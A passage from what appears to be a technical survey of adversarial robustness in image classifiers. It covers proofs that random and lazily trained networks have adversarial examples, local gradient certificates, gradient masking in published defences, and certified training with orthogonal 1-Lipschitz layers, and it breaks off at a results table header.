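Montanari and Wu removed the limits on width by proving only that the score is nearly linear along the line the attacker follows, rather than throughout a whole ball. This is difficult because the line's direction depends on the same random weights as the score. In a two-layer network, though, the neurons' slopes depend on the first-layer weights only through the values that the neurons receive at the input. Montanari and Wu can therefore fix these values and treat the remaining randomness in the weights as a fresh draw.

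Daniely and Mehalel then proved the result for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it has far less randomness than a fully connected layer of the same size. They split the input space into spatial frequencies, which a convolution treats separately, and showed that the convolution amplifies no frequency by more than a constant factor. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but they conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

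| Theorem | Random network, of fixed depth | Widths covered | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | From about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | One step |
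| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | Any width that grows with d | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Channels cannot increase much between layers | One step |

All of these attacks have a length of about ‖x‖/√d, up to constants and slowly growing factors. For the convolutional networks, d is the total number of input values, and the theorem assumes that most of these values are not close to zero. It also requires the number of channels, including the input's, to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. Colour photographs don't meet this condition as their resolution grows, because they always have three channels.

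### Very deep networks, and a proof without gradients

The restriction to fixed depth matters, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, each of a suitable width, is nearly constant. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between its scores at any two inputs of length 1 is at most about √(log d/d). This happens because every random ReLU layer makes inputs more alike. According to a formula they use, two inputs at right angles are on average about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer, 60 degrees after two and 53 degrees after three. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction, so the last layer gives them almost the same score.

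Such a network has no adversarial examples, and large certificates would be valid everywhere. But it predicts the same class for every input, so with two equally common classes its certified accuracy would be 50%.

Montanari and Wu note that this example depends on the classes being unbalanced. If a network assigns a substantial share of the input space to each class, geometry alone forces most inputs to lie near the boundary. They expect that a very deep, balanced random network would still have adversarial examples. But its score would be rougher, so a single gradient step would probably be less likely to find them.

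In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) turns the geometric idea into a proof. The proof applies the same rotation to the vector of channel values at every position of the input. A random first layer has no preferred orientation, so running a random network on a fixed input is equivalent to running a fixed network on a randomly rotated input. If the activation function is odd, like tanh, negating the input negates the score, so half of the rotated inputs fall in each class, ignoring scores of exactly zero. An isoperimetric inequality implies that almost every point in a high-dimensional space of rotations lies close to any set that fills half of the space, so almost every rotated input is close to one in the other class.

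Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as the weights are chosen independently of the first layer. The proof never uses the gradient at the input, so it also covers networks whose scores are flat around the input and steep at the boundary. For such networks, the first-order explanation would give the wrong reason for the vulnerability or predict no vulnerability. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which all the layers are random.

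The proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial examples, and its distances are often longer than those of the gradient proofs. The distance is at most τ‖x‖/√(k − 2) with probability 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), where k is the number of channels. A probability of about 91% requires τ = 10, so the bound is only useful if there are well over 100 channels. In a fully connected network, every input value counts as a channel, and with 3,072 of them this bound is 18% of the input's length.

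### Networks that stay near their initial weights

Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not automatically apply to trained networks. But in a very wide network, each weight may need to change only slightly to fit the data. Theorists call this lazy training, and much of deep learning theory relies on it because it lets them prove that training succeeds.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks in which each neuron's incoming weight vector stays within C₀/√m of its starting point, where m is the number of neurons and C₀ is a constant. It assumes that inputs have length 1 and dimension d, and that m is between d^2.4 and roughly exp(d^0.24). For any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction of every such network.

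The proof shows that all three statements still hold after training. The output is a sum over m neurons divided by √m, so small weight changes can shift the score by at most m × (C₀/√m)/√m = C₀. Only about √m of the m neurons can switch between on and off, so the gradient stays large and nearly constant around the input.

The theorem covers every network in this region at once, so it applies however the network was trained, including by adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, at least 90% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example within distance 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Certified accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 10%. To train a two-layer network of this kind to higher certified accuracy, a method has to move the weights out of the region.

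The weights may not have to move far for a network to become robust. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and whenever an update took the weights outside a permitted region around their initial values, they moved them back into it. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under a PGD attack dropped sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d. In a second experiment, they fixed the perturbation at 0.2, used the full 784 pixels, and varied how far the weights could move. Once the limit exceeded about 25/√m, training could produce networks that resisted PGD completely. For 1,000 neurons, that limit is about 0.8, or around 3% of the initial weight vectors' length of about 28, so a small movement was enough, at least on this easy task and against this attack.

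### Robust networks that gradient descent does not find

Even if robust networks exist outside the lazy region, ordinary training can fail to reach them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for such data, and changing its prediction on any training example takes a perturbation proportional to √d, the largest order of magnitude possible. Yet if gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss classifies all the examples correctly, it converges to a network that much smaller perturbations can fool.

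Their simplest example shows why. It has d training examples, half in each class, and each example is √d in its own coordinate and zero in the others. The two networks they compare each have one neuron per example and give every example a score of magnitude 1 with the correct sign.

In the robust network, each neuron has a negative bias that keeps it off unless the input is close to its own example. A perturbation must have length at least √d/2 to switch on another neuron or switch off the right one. The fragile network has weights half as large and no biases. At each training example, all the other neurons receive exactly zero, so even a tiny perturbation in the right direction switches them on. An attacker can move the input towards all the examples of the opposite class at once, and a perturbation of length 2√2 changes the score from 1 to −1. With d = 784, the distances are 14 for the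 robust network and 2.8 for the fragile one.

The gradient at a training example wrongly suggests that the fragile network is the more robust of the two. If we take the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, as common software does, this gradient has length 2/√d in the robust network and 1/√d in the fragile one. The first-order estimate for the fragile network puts the boundary at a distance of √d. But as soon as the attacker moves the input away from the training example, neurons switch on and give the score a slope of about 0.7 in the direction of the attack.

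Gradient flow tends towards the fragile kind of network because these losses are known to favour small weights. It converges towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing weight size while giving every training example a score of at least 1. The fragile network achieves these scores with smaller weights than the robust one and without bias terms. A linear classifier with small weights and a fixed score on the training data is robust, but Vardi and colleagues show that small weights do not guarantee robustness in networks with even one hidden layer.

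The perturbation in their theorem is the same for every example except for its sign. It depends only on the training data, so it would also fool other two-layer networks that gradient flow reaches on that data. This fits the observation that adversarial images transfer between networks. The theorem is limited to small training sets, with about √d examples if the inputs are random. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random examples, at least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and one small shared perturbation changed the predictions on all of those.

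Two later papers study clustered data, which is more realistic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient flow finds two-layer networks that generalize well but are not robust, even though robust ones exist. On similar data with k clusters, *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent reaches a robust radius about √k times smaller than the achievable one. By contrast, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient flow on a four-parameter network converges to the most robust solution once the loss falls below 0.5.

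None of this rules out certified networks. Vardi and colleagues' proof that their hand-built network is robust also certifies each training example, with a radius that grows as √d. At those examples the network's gradient shrinks as 2/√d while its margin stays at 1, whereas the gradient of a random network stays above a constant. Gradient flow on the usual losses would not lead to this network, but a different training objective or a constraint on the weights might. Daniely and Schacham similarly wrote that we should expect adversarial examples in random networks "unless we impose restrictions on the weights and/or the examples", which certified training does deliberately.

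## Classifiers that are flat around the data and steep between classes

The robust network that Vardi and colleagues built by hand has a small gradient at its training examples. In a more extreme case, the gradient at the data is exactly zero, and the score changes only in a narrow strip between the classes.

Suppose the data are two points on the real line, −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class. Let the score be s(x) = clip(kx, −1, 1), which equals kx when kx is between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 otherwise. With k = 10, this is the one-dimensional score from the first section.

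For every k ≥ 1, the score is −1 at the first input, 1 at the second and 0 at x = 0. The decision boundary is therefore always at 0, a distance of 1 from both inputs. Raising k only narrows the strip where the score changes, which is 2/k wide.

| k | Slope at the data, towards the boundary | Steepest slope | Radius certified from the steepest slope | Radius certified from slopes inside a ball | True radius |
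|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The first-order explanation concerns the gradient at the input. For k = 10 that gradient is zero, so the theory predicts no vulnerability. This is correct for small perturbations, but the theory also implies that the boundary is infinitely far away, which is false. The four classifiers make the same prediction at every input, so they are equally fragile. A theory about large gradients anywhere, rather than at the input, would wrongly predict that the classifier with k = 100 is a hundred times as fragile as the one with k = 1.

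### A certificate from nearby gradients

At x = 1 with k = 10, dividing the margin by the steepest slope certifies a radius of only 0.1. The local bound of Hein and Andriushchenko from the first section certifies 0.9, because the score is flat within that distance of the point.

Their theorem covers any number of classes. Let m_j be the lead of the predicted class c over another class j, meaning the difference between their scores at x. Let G_j(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of this difference within distance R of x. The certified radius is then

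α = max over R > 0 of min( R, min over j of m_j / G_j(R) ).

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ, where δ is a perturbation of length at most R that changes the prediction from c to j. Class c loses its whole lead along this line, and the loss is the integral of the gradient of the score difference multiplied by δ. Hölder's inequality limits that product to the dual norm of the gradient times the norm of δ, so

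m_j ≤ ‖δ‖ × (average dual norm of the gradient along the line) ≤ ‖δ‖ × G_j(R),

where the second step holds because the line stays inside the ball. The length of δ is therefore at least m_j/G_j(R).

For general k, the flat region extends a distance of 1 − 1/k from x = 1 towards the boundary, and the theorem certifies the larger of that distance and 1/k. The certified radius falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.5 at k = 2, then climbs back towards 1 as k increases further and the score gets steeper.

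The first inequality in the proof gives a tighter bound than the theorem, because it implies that the distance to the boundary is at least the lead divided by the average gradient on the way there. Between x = 1 and x = 0, the score with k = 10 is flat for a distance of 0.9 and has slope 10 for the last 0.1. The average slope is 1, which is between the slope of 0 at the data and the maximum of 10, so the inequality gives the true radius of 1. It does so for every k. In a real network, nobody knows the path to the nearest boundary point in advance, so the theorem has to bound the gradient over the whole ball.

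Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem applies only to scores with a continuous gradient, and the clip score has kinks at −1/k and 1/k. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks with a simpler proof that works directly from the local Lipschitz constant instead of integrating gradients. At a kink, they use the slope in each direction separately. Their extension covers the clip score, which is a ReLU network with two hidden units because it equals ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1.

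Luo and colleagues describe the Clarke subdifferential, a more general tool for handling kinks. It replaces the missing gradient with a set containing all limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. At x = 0.1 with k = 10, this set contains every slope from 0 to 10.

Bounding G_j(R) is the difficult step in practice. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer of softplus units, which are smooth versions of the ReLU. They warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers, because it has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

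They also measured how much the local bound improves on a global one. The table shows the radius certified by the global bound as a share of the radius certified by the local one, averaged over test images, for networks trained in four ways.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (penalizing large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
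| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local certificates were larger in every case, by a factor of about 1.4 to 8. Some of this gain may not come from flat regions, because the global bound multiplies the largest slopes of the two layers, and that product can exceed the network's steepest slope.

### How steep the score has to be

A classifier that is flat around its data must still be steeper somewhere between classes. Suppose its score is 1 at one input and −1 at another, a distance D away. The score drops by 2 along the straight line between them, so by the mean value theorem its slope along the line has magnitude 2/D at some point. The gradient there has a dual norm of at least 2/D.

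If the score is also constant within a distance ε of both inputs, the whole drop must happen over the remaining distance of D − 2ε, so the gradient must reach at least 2/(D − 2ε). The clip scores are no steeper than these bounds require. Their inputs are 2 apart, so the first bound is 1, which is the slope for k = 1. With k = 10, the score is constant within 0.9 of both inputs, so the second bound is 2/(2 − 1.8) = 10, which is the slope for k = 10.

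A classifier of real images has to be steeper when images of different classes are closer together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For every training and test image in four datasets, they measured the l-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The last two columns apply the two slope bounds to the distances between training images.

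| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images (D) | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | 2/D | 2/(D − 2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 21.3 | 62.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 11.1 | 11.8 |

The largest pixel-value difference between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 (54 of the 255 brightness steps), almost seven times the usual perturbation limit. A score that is 1 on one image and −1 on the other must have a gradient with an l1 norm of at least 9.4 somewhere between them. If the score is constant within the perturbation ball around each image, that minimum rises to 13.3. An l1 norm of 9.4 is an average of only about 0.003 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

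Slopes of this size still allow a certificate. If a score has margins of 1 and its slope never exceeds 9.4, dividing the margin by the steepest slope certifies a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. With a steepest slope of 13.3, the certified radius is 0.075.

SVHN leaves less room between classes. A score that is constant within 0.031 of the two closest SVHN images needs a slope of at least 62.5, so the global calculation certifies a radius of at most 1/62.5 = 0.016, about half the usual ε. The local theorem certifies all of ε. The global calculation falls short of ε for such a score whenever D is less than 4ε. A gentler score with a slope of 21.3 has a global certificate of 0.047, which is larger than ε.

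The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few training images. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN: one very noisy image and two copies of a different image, one labeled 1 and the other 5. No classifier, however steep, can get both copies right. They also removed three such pairs and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

All these distances are minimums over finite collections of images, so adding images can lower them but not raise them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes might be closer together or even touch. They argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible.

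Separation is also sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. For two classes, Yang and colleagues define the score

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r,

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest member. Moving x by one unit changes each distance by at most one unit, so f changes by at most 2/2r = 1/r. For a member of the positive class, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Dividing the margin by the slope then certifies a radius of r for every member of both classes.

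For inputs at −1 and 1, r is 1 and the formula gives clip(x, −1, 1), the least steep of the clip scores. The formula's slope of 1/r equals 2/D when the closest pair is exactly 2r apart, so no score with the same values at the data can be less steep. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for slopes near the data, but the same inequality limits the slope everywhere.

With more than two classes, the classifier scores each class by the input's distance to that class divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. At a data point, the correct class scores zero and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score and the prediction stays the same.

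The proof assumes that we know every possible member of each class, including images outside the training set. It therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to learn one, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with existing methods fall well short of such a classifier. Still, the proof establishes that robustness on separated data requires neither a flat score around the data nor a steep one between the classes.

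### Sharp transitions and smooth ones

Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, argue that a limit on the slope over the whole input space can be the wrong requirement, because one should expect a classifier's output to change sharply near class boundaries. They define robustness around the data instead. A network F is α-robust with radius r if

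‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ α‖δ‖

for every training input x and every perturbation δ shorter than r. The smallest α for which this holds describes how fast the output can move away from its value at the data.

This differs slightly from a local Lipschitz constant because it compares each point in the ball only with the centre, not with every other point. For the clip score at x = 1 with k = 10, the smallest α is 0 up to a radius of 0.9. At a radius of 1 it is 1, because the score has fallen by 1 over a distance of 1. The local Lipschitz constant over the same ball is 10. For every k of at least 1, the smallest α at this radius is 1, and dividing the margin by it gives the true radius exactly. However, finding this α in a real network requires finding the worst perturbation in the ball, which is as hard as the original problem.

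Lassance and colleagues' own example corresponds to an infinite k. They take two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps at the hyperplane halfway between them. This classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet its output is constant around each point out to half the distance between them, so the smallest α within that radius is zero.

They also estimated how many pairs of training images rule out a given Lipschitz constant in the l-infinity norm, assuming an output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. They write that the training error cannot reach zero unless the constant is larger than about 4. The CIFAR-10 distances give a similar figure, since an output that changes by 1 over a distance of 0.212 needs a slope of 4.7. However, this threshold depends on requiring outputs of exactly 0 and 1. Outputs a tenth as large would give the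 same predictions with a tenth of the slope.

Measurements on trained networks did not show the sharp transitions one might expect from a robust classifier. Lassance and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 training images, added random noise to each image 1,000 times, and estimated the smallest α at a range of radii. In an ordinary network, α rose fastest and levelled off at the highest value. In an adversarially trained network, it levelled off at a much lower value, and most of the increase came at radii between 0.2 and 0.4. In a network designed to have a small slope everywhere, α hardly changed with the radius. They conclude that robust networks should change smoothly near class boundaries.

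The ordinary network misclassified 31.6% of images with common damage such as blur and noise, compared with 28.5% for the network with a small slope everywhere and 18.8% for the adversarially trained one. The network with a small slope everywhere made the most mistakes on clean images, at 20.9%. But the networks had different architectures, and an undefended network with the same architecture as the adversarially trained one misclassified 24.4% of damaged images. Architecture therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on damaged images.

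This evidence has little bearing on worst-case perturbations. The estimates of α come from random noise, which rarely points in the direction that changes a network's output fastest, so they are probably much too low. None of the error rates were measured under attack.

Changing k in the clip scores has no effect on the radius, so a smooth transition is not what makes a classifier robust. A limited slope keeps the boundary away from the data, while with a steep score the boundary can be very close to the data.

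### A boundary close to a flat region

The score clip(100(x − 0.95), −1, 1) equals 1 at x = 1 and has zero slope there. It stays constant within a distance of 0.04, then falls from 1 to −1 between x = 0.96 and x = 0.94. The boundary is at x = 0.95, so an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.05, a twentieth of what the clip scores centred on zero require.

The gradient at the input doesn't show how close the boundary is, even when combined with the margin and the steepest slope. At x = 1, the centred score clip(100x, −1, 1) has the same margin and zero gradient as the shifted score, and its steepest slope is also 100, but its boundary is 1 unit away. The two scores differ only in where the slope is. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem distinguishes them because it uses the size of the flat region, certifying a radius of 0.99 for the centred score and 0.04 for the shifted one.

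Finlay and Oberman point out that ReLU networks can behave like the shifted score, with a loss that rises rapidly after a very small perturbation even though the gradient at the input is small. Gradient-based attacks then miss the adversarial example, so the network looks robust. At x = 1, for instance, the gradient gives FGSM no direction, and PGD doesn't move if it starts from the original input.

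Starting PGD from a random point helps in one dimension but much less in high dimensions. For example, the score of a colour image with 3,072 values might depend on only one of them, in the way just described. A random point in an l2 ball of radius 0.1 around the image typically differs from it by about 0.002 in any one value. The slope begins 0.04 away in that value, and a random point reaches it with probability less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

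The same problem affects estimates of the local slope based on sampling. Weng and colleagues wanted to apply the local bound to large ImageNet networks, but no one could compute the largest gradient in a ball for networks of that size. They instead sampled gradients at random points near the input and estimated the largest one using extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Their CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate. For the 3,072-value image, all the sampled gradients would be zero, so the method would find no limit on robustness within the ball, even though the boundary is 0.05 away.

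CLEVER scores agreed well with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed. Weng and colleagues also reported higher scores for networks with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier one. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and showed that networks without useful gradients could receive scores that were too high. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the defence may have removed the gradients only where CLEVER samples them.

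*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adapted the score to networks that apply a non-differentiable transformation to their input, a common way of masking gradients. It also added a version for twice-differentiable networks. Both versions still rely on sampling, so neither provides a certificate.

### Loss gradients that shrink when scores are rescaled

As the first section showed, the loss gradient can almost vanish where the score is steep, because the network is very confident. The table gives the gradient's size for the two-class logistic loss, starting from a margin of 1 and a score slope of 1. Dividing the scores by 10 also shrinks the loss gradient, but by less than multiplying them by 10 does.

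| Scores multiplied by | Margin | Score slope | Loss gradient | First-order distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The original scores have a loss gradient almost 600 times as large as the scores multiplied by 10, but exactly the same adversarial examples.

This limits how far the close relation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between the mean loss gradient and vulnerability generalizes. Their networks shared an architecture and a training loss, so training probably set the scales of their scores in similar ways. Multiplying the scores of one of these trained networks by 10 would move it far off the curve relating gradient to vulnerability without changing its robustness.

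Rescaling can also change an attack's outcome because of the numerical rounding described in the first section. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the computed loss gradient can be exactly zero once a two-class margin exceeds about 18. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows this on a CIFAR-10 network from earlier work. At the network's original scale, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

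Attackers can avoid the exponential by using the difference between two scores as their loss. According to the paper, this loss also depends on the scale, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle still hide the gradient.

Finlay and Oberman use the same reasoning to explain why some versions of defensive distillation only seem to help. These versions change the softmax temperature, a number the network divides its scores by before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly with the input, but it also pushes them all towards the same value. The gradient and the gap an attacker has to close shrink together, so robustness doesn't improve. A very low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the output becomes flat around most inputs and extremely steep at the boundary.

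### Defences that hide gradients

Gradient masking means that a network has no useful gradients for an attack to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the perturbation limits used in the original papers.

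The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways. Some included a step without a usable derivative, some made random changes to the input or the network, and others passed the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. In each case, Athalye and colleagues recovered a useful gradient by approximating the step without a usable derivative, averaging over the randomness or rewriting the problem.

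A small example shows why such approximations work. Rounding x to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score s(x) = x turns the score into a staircase whose slope is zero except at the jumps. The prediction still changes near x = 0, because rounding moves an input by at most 0.05. An attacker who ignores the rounding and follows the slope of the original score moves in the right direction and crosses the boundary at almost the same distance as without rounding.

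Athalye and colleagues found that two of the defences they examined did not mask gradients, and one of these was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Attacks reduced its accuracy but did not invalidate the original claims. The study left out two defences with provable guarantees. Masking gradients can't inflate a valid certificate, because the certificate doesn't depend on whether any attack succeeds.

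They also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than multi-step ones;
- attacks that don't use the network's gradients do better than attacks that do;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate.

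Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might not identify every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that other researchers had nevertheless begun to treat them as a sufficient test. It studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and concluded that the five signs miss some masked gradients and can't establish whether a defence is robust. For instance, random sampling would never expose the 3,072-value image with a boundary 0.05 away, but an unlimited gradient attack would expose it by failing.

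Masked gradients are a problem for the first-order explanation, which assumes that the network and its loss are differentiable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether their theory can explain the vulnerability of networks with masked gradients. They reply that Athalye and colleagues defeated defences that mask gradients by constructing approximate gradients from differentiable networks. They therefore consider it essential to explain why differentiable networks are vulnerable, even for someone interested in non-differentiable ones.

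The reply is convincing when a defence surrounds an ordinary network and leaves its decision boundary roughly in place, because the theory can then use the underlying network's gradient. But the reply doesn't justify predictions based on the defended network's own gradient, which is zero in the rounding example whether the boundary is near or far. Similarly, first-order reasoning gives the correct radius for the clip scores only if we replace the steep score with a gentler one that has the same boundary.

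## Networks whose slope is bounded everywhere

Replacing a steep score with a gentler one is easy on the real line because we can see where the boundary is. We don't know where a network's boundary is, so designers of Lipschitz networks limit the slope of every layer and let training find a boundary under that constraint. Most of these networks are 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the vector of class scores by at most that distance.

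Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the whole network. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A network whose layers never stretch distances is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants usually far overestimates the maximum slope, as with the figure of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet. This happens because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Layers that preserve length in every direction don't have this problem.

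### Building a layer that preserves length

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. An orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I) leaves the length of every vector unchanged. But an ordinary training step adds a small correction to W, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid this by training a different matrix, V, which can take almost any values. Their BRO layer computes the weights from it:

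W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. The matrix W = I − 2P subtracts this projection twice, which reflects the vector by reversing its component in that space. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W maps (5, 0) to (3, −4), which still has length 5. W stays orthogonal when training changes V to any other nonzero column. V needs fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible V always gives W = −I, so the layer could learn nothing.

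For a convolutional layer, Lai and colleagues first apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into one channel-mixing matrix at each spatial frequency. They use the formula above for each matrix and transform the result back.

A ReLU activation never stretches distances, but it shrinks many of them by setting negative values to zero. After many layers, the scores may change far more slowly than the limit allows, which leaves small margins. Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which sorts each pair of values and so preserves the vector's length. For example, it turns (−3, 5) into (5, −3).

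*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrix W directly. Each update multiplies W by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A (Aᵀ = −A). This exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but updates in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are enough. Once per pass through the training data, the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

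LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. These savings allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

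A certificate is valid only if the layers satisfy the limit. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, checked one published type of orthogonal convolution and found Lipschitz constants above 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way of computing a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radius. They also describe an audit of a widely used certifier. A flaw in the certifier let a network pass as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

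### The margins that certificates need

With L = 1, the certificate from the first section is the margin divided by √2, because in the worst case a move of length δ lowers the top score by δ/√2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount. Researchers usually test l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

An ordinary network can reach any margin by increasing its weights, and larger margins lower the cross-entropy loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives this loss to zero on data with at least two labels, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This happens because the scores of two inputs with different labels move infinitely far apart while the inputs stay the same distance apart. On MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.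 Gradients can thus grow during training with little effect on accuracy.

A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, but the usual loss has a different drawback for it. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has size 1/(1 + e^s), where s is the score in favour of the correct class. This is 0.43 for an image that the network gets right with s = 0.3 and 0.57 for one that it gets wrong with s = −0.3. Images that are already correct therefore influence training almost as much as mistakes do, and training mainly raises the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that a network with the highest possible average margin can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap.

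The remedy is to multiply the scores by a constant τ inside the loss. With τ = 20, the two factors become 0.002 and 0.998, so training concentrates on the mistakes. Raising τ favours accuracy over large average margins.

Other losses include the desired radius ε directly. The hinge loss max(0, √2·ε − margin) is zero once the network certifies the image at that radius. Another approach subtracts an offset, typically √2·ε, from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only when that class leads the others by more than the offset.

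Lai and colleagues add a factor that reduces the loss on images whose margins are already large, so the network can improve the margins of the others. They call this logit annealing. On CIFAR-100, it raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with cross-entropy.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, with the largest LipNeXt networks. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent at each l2 radius. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

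| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
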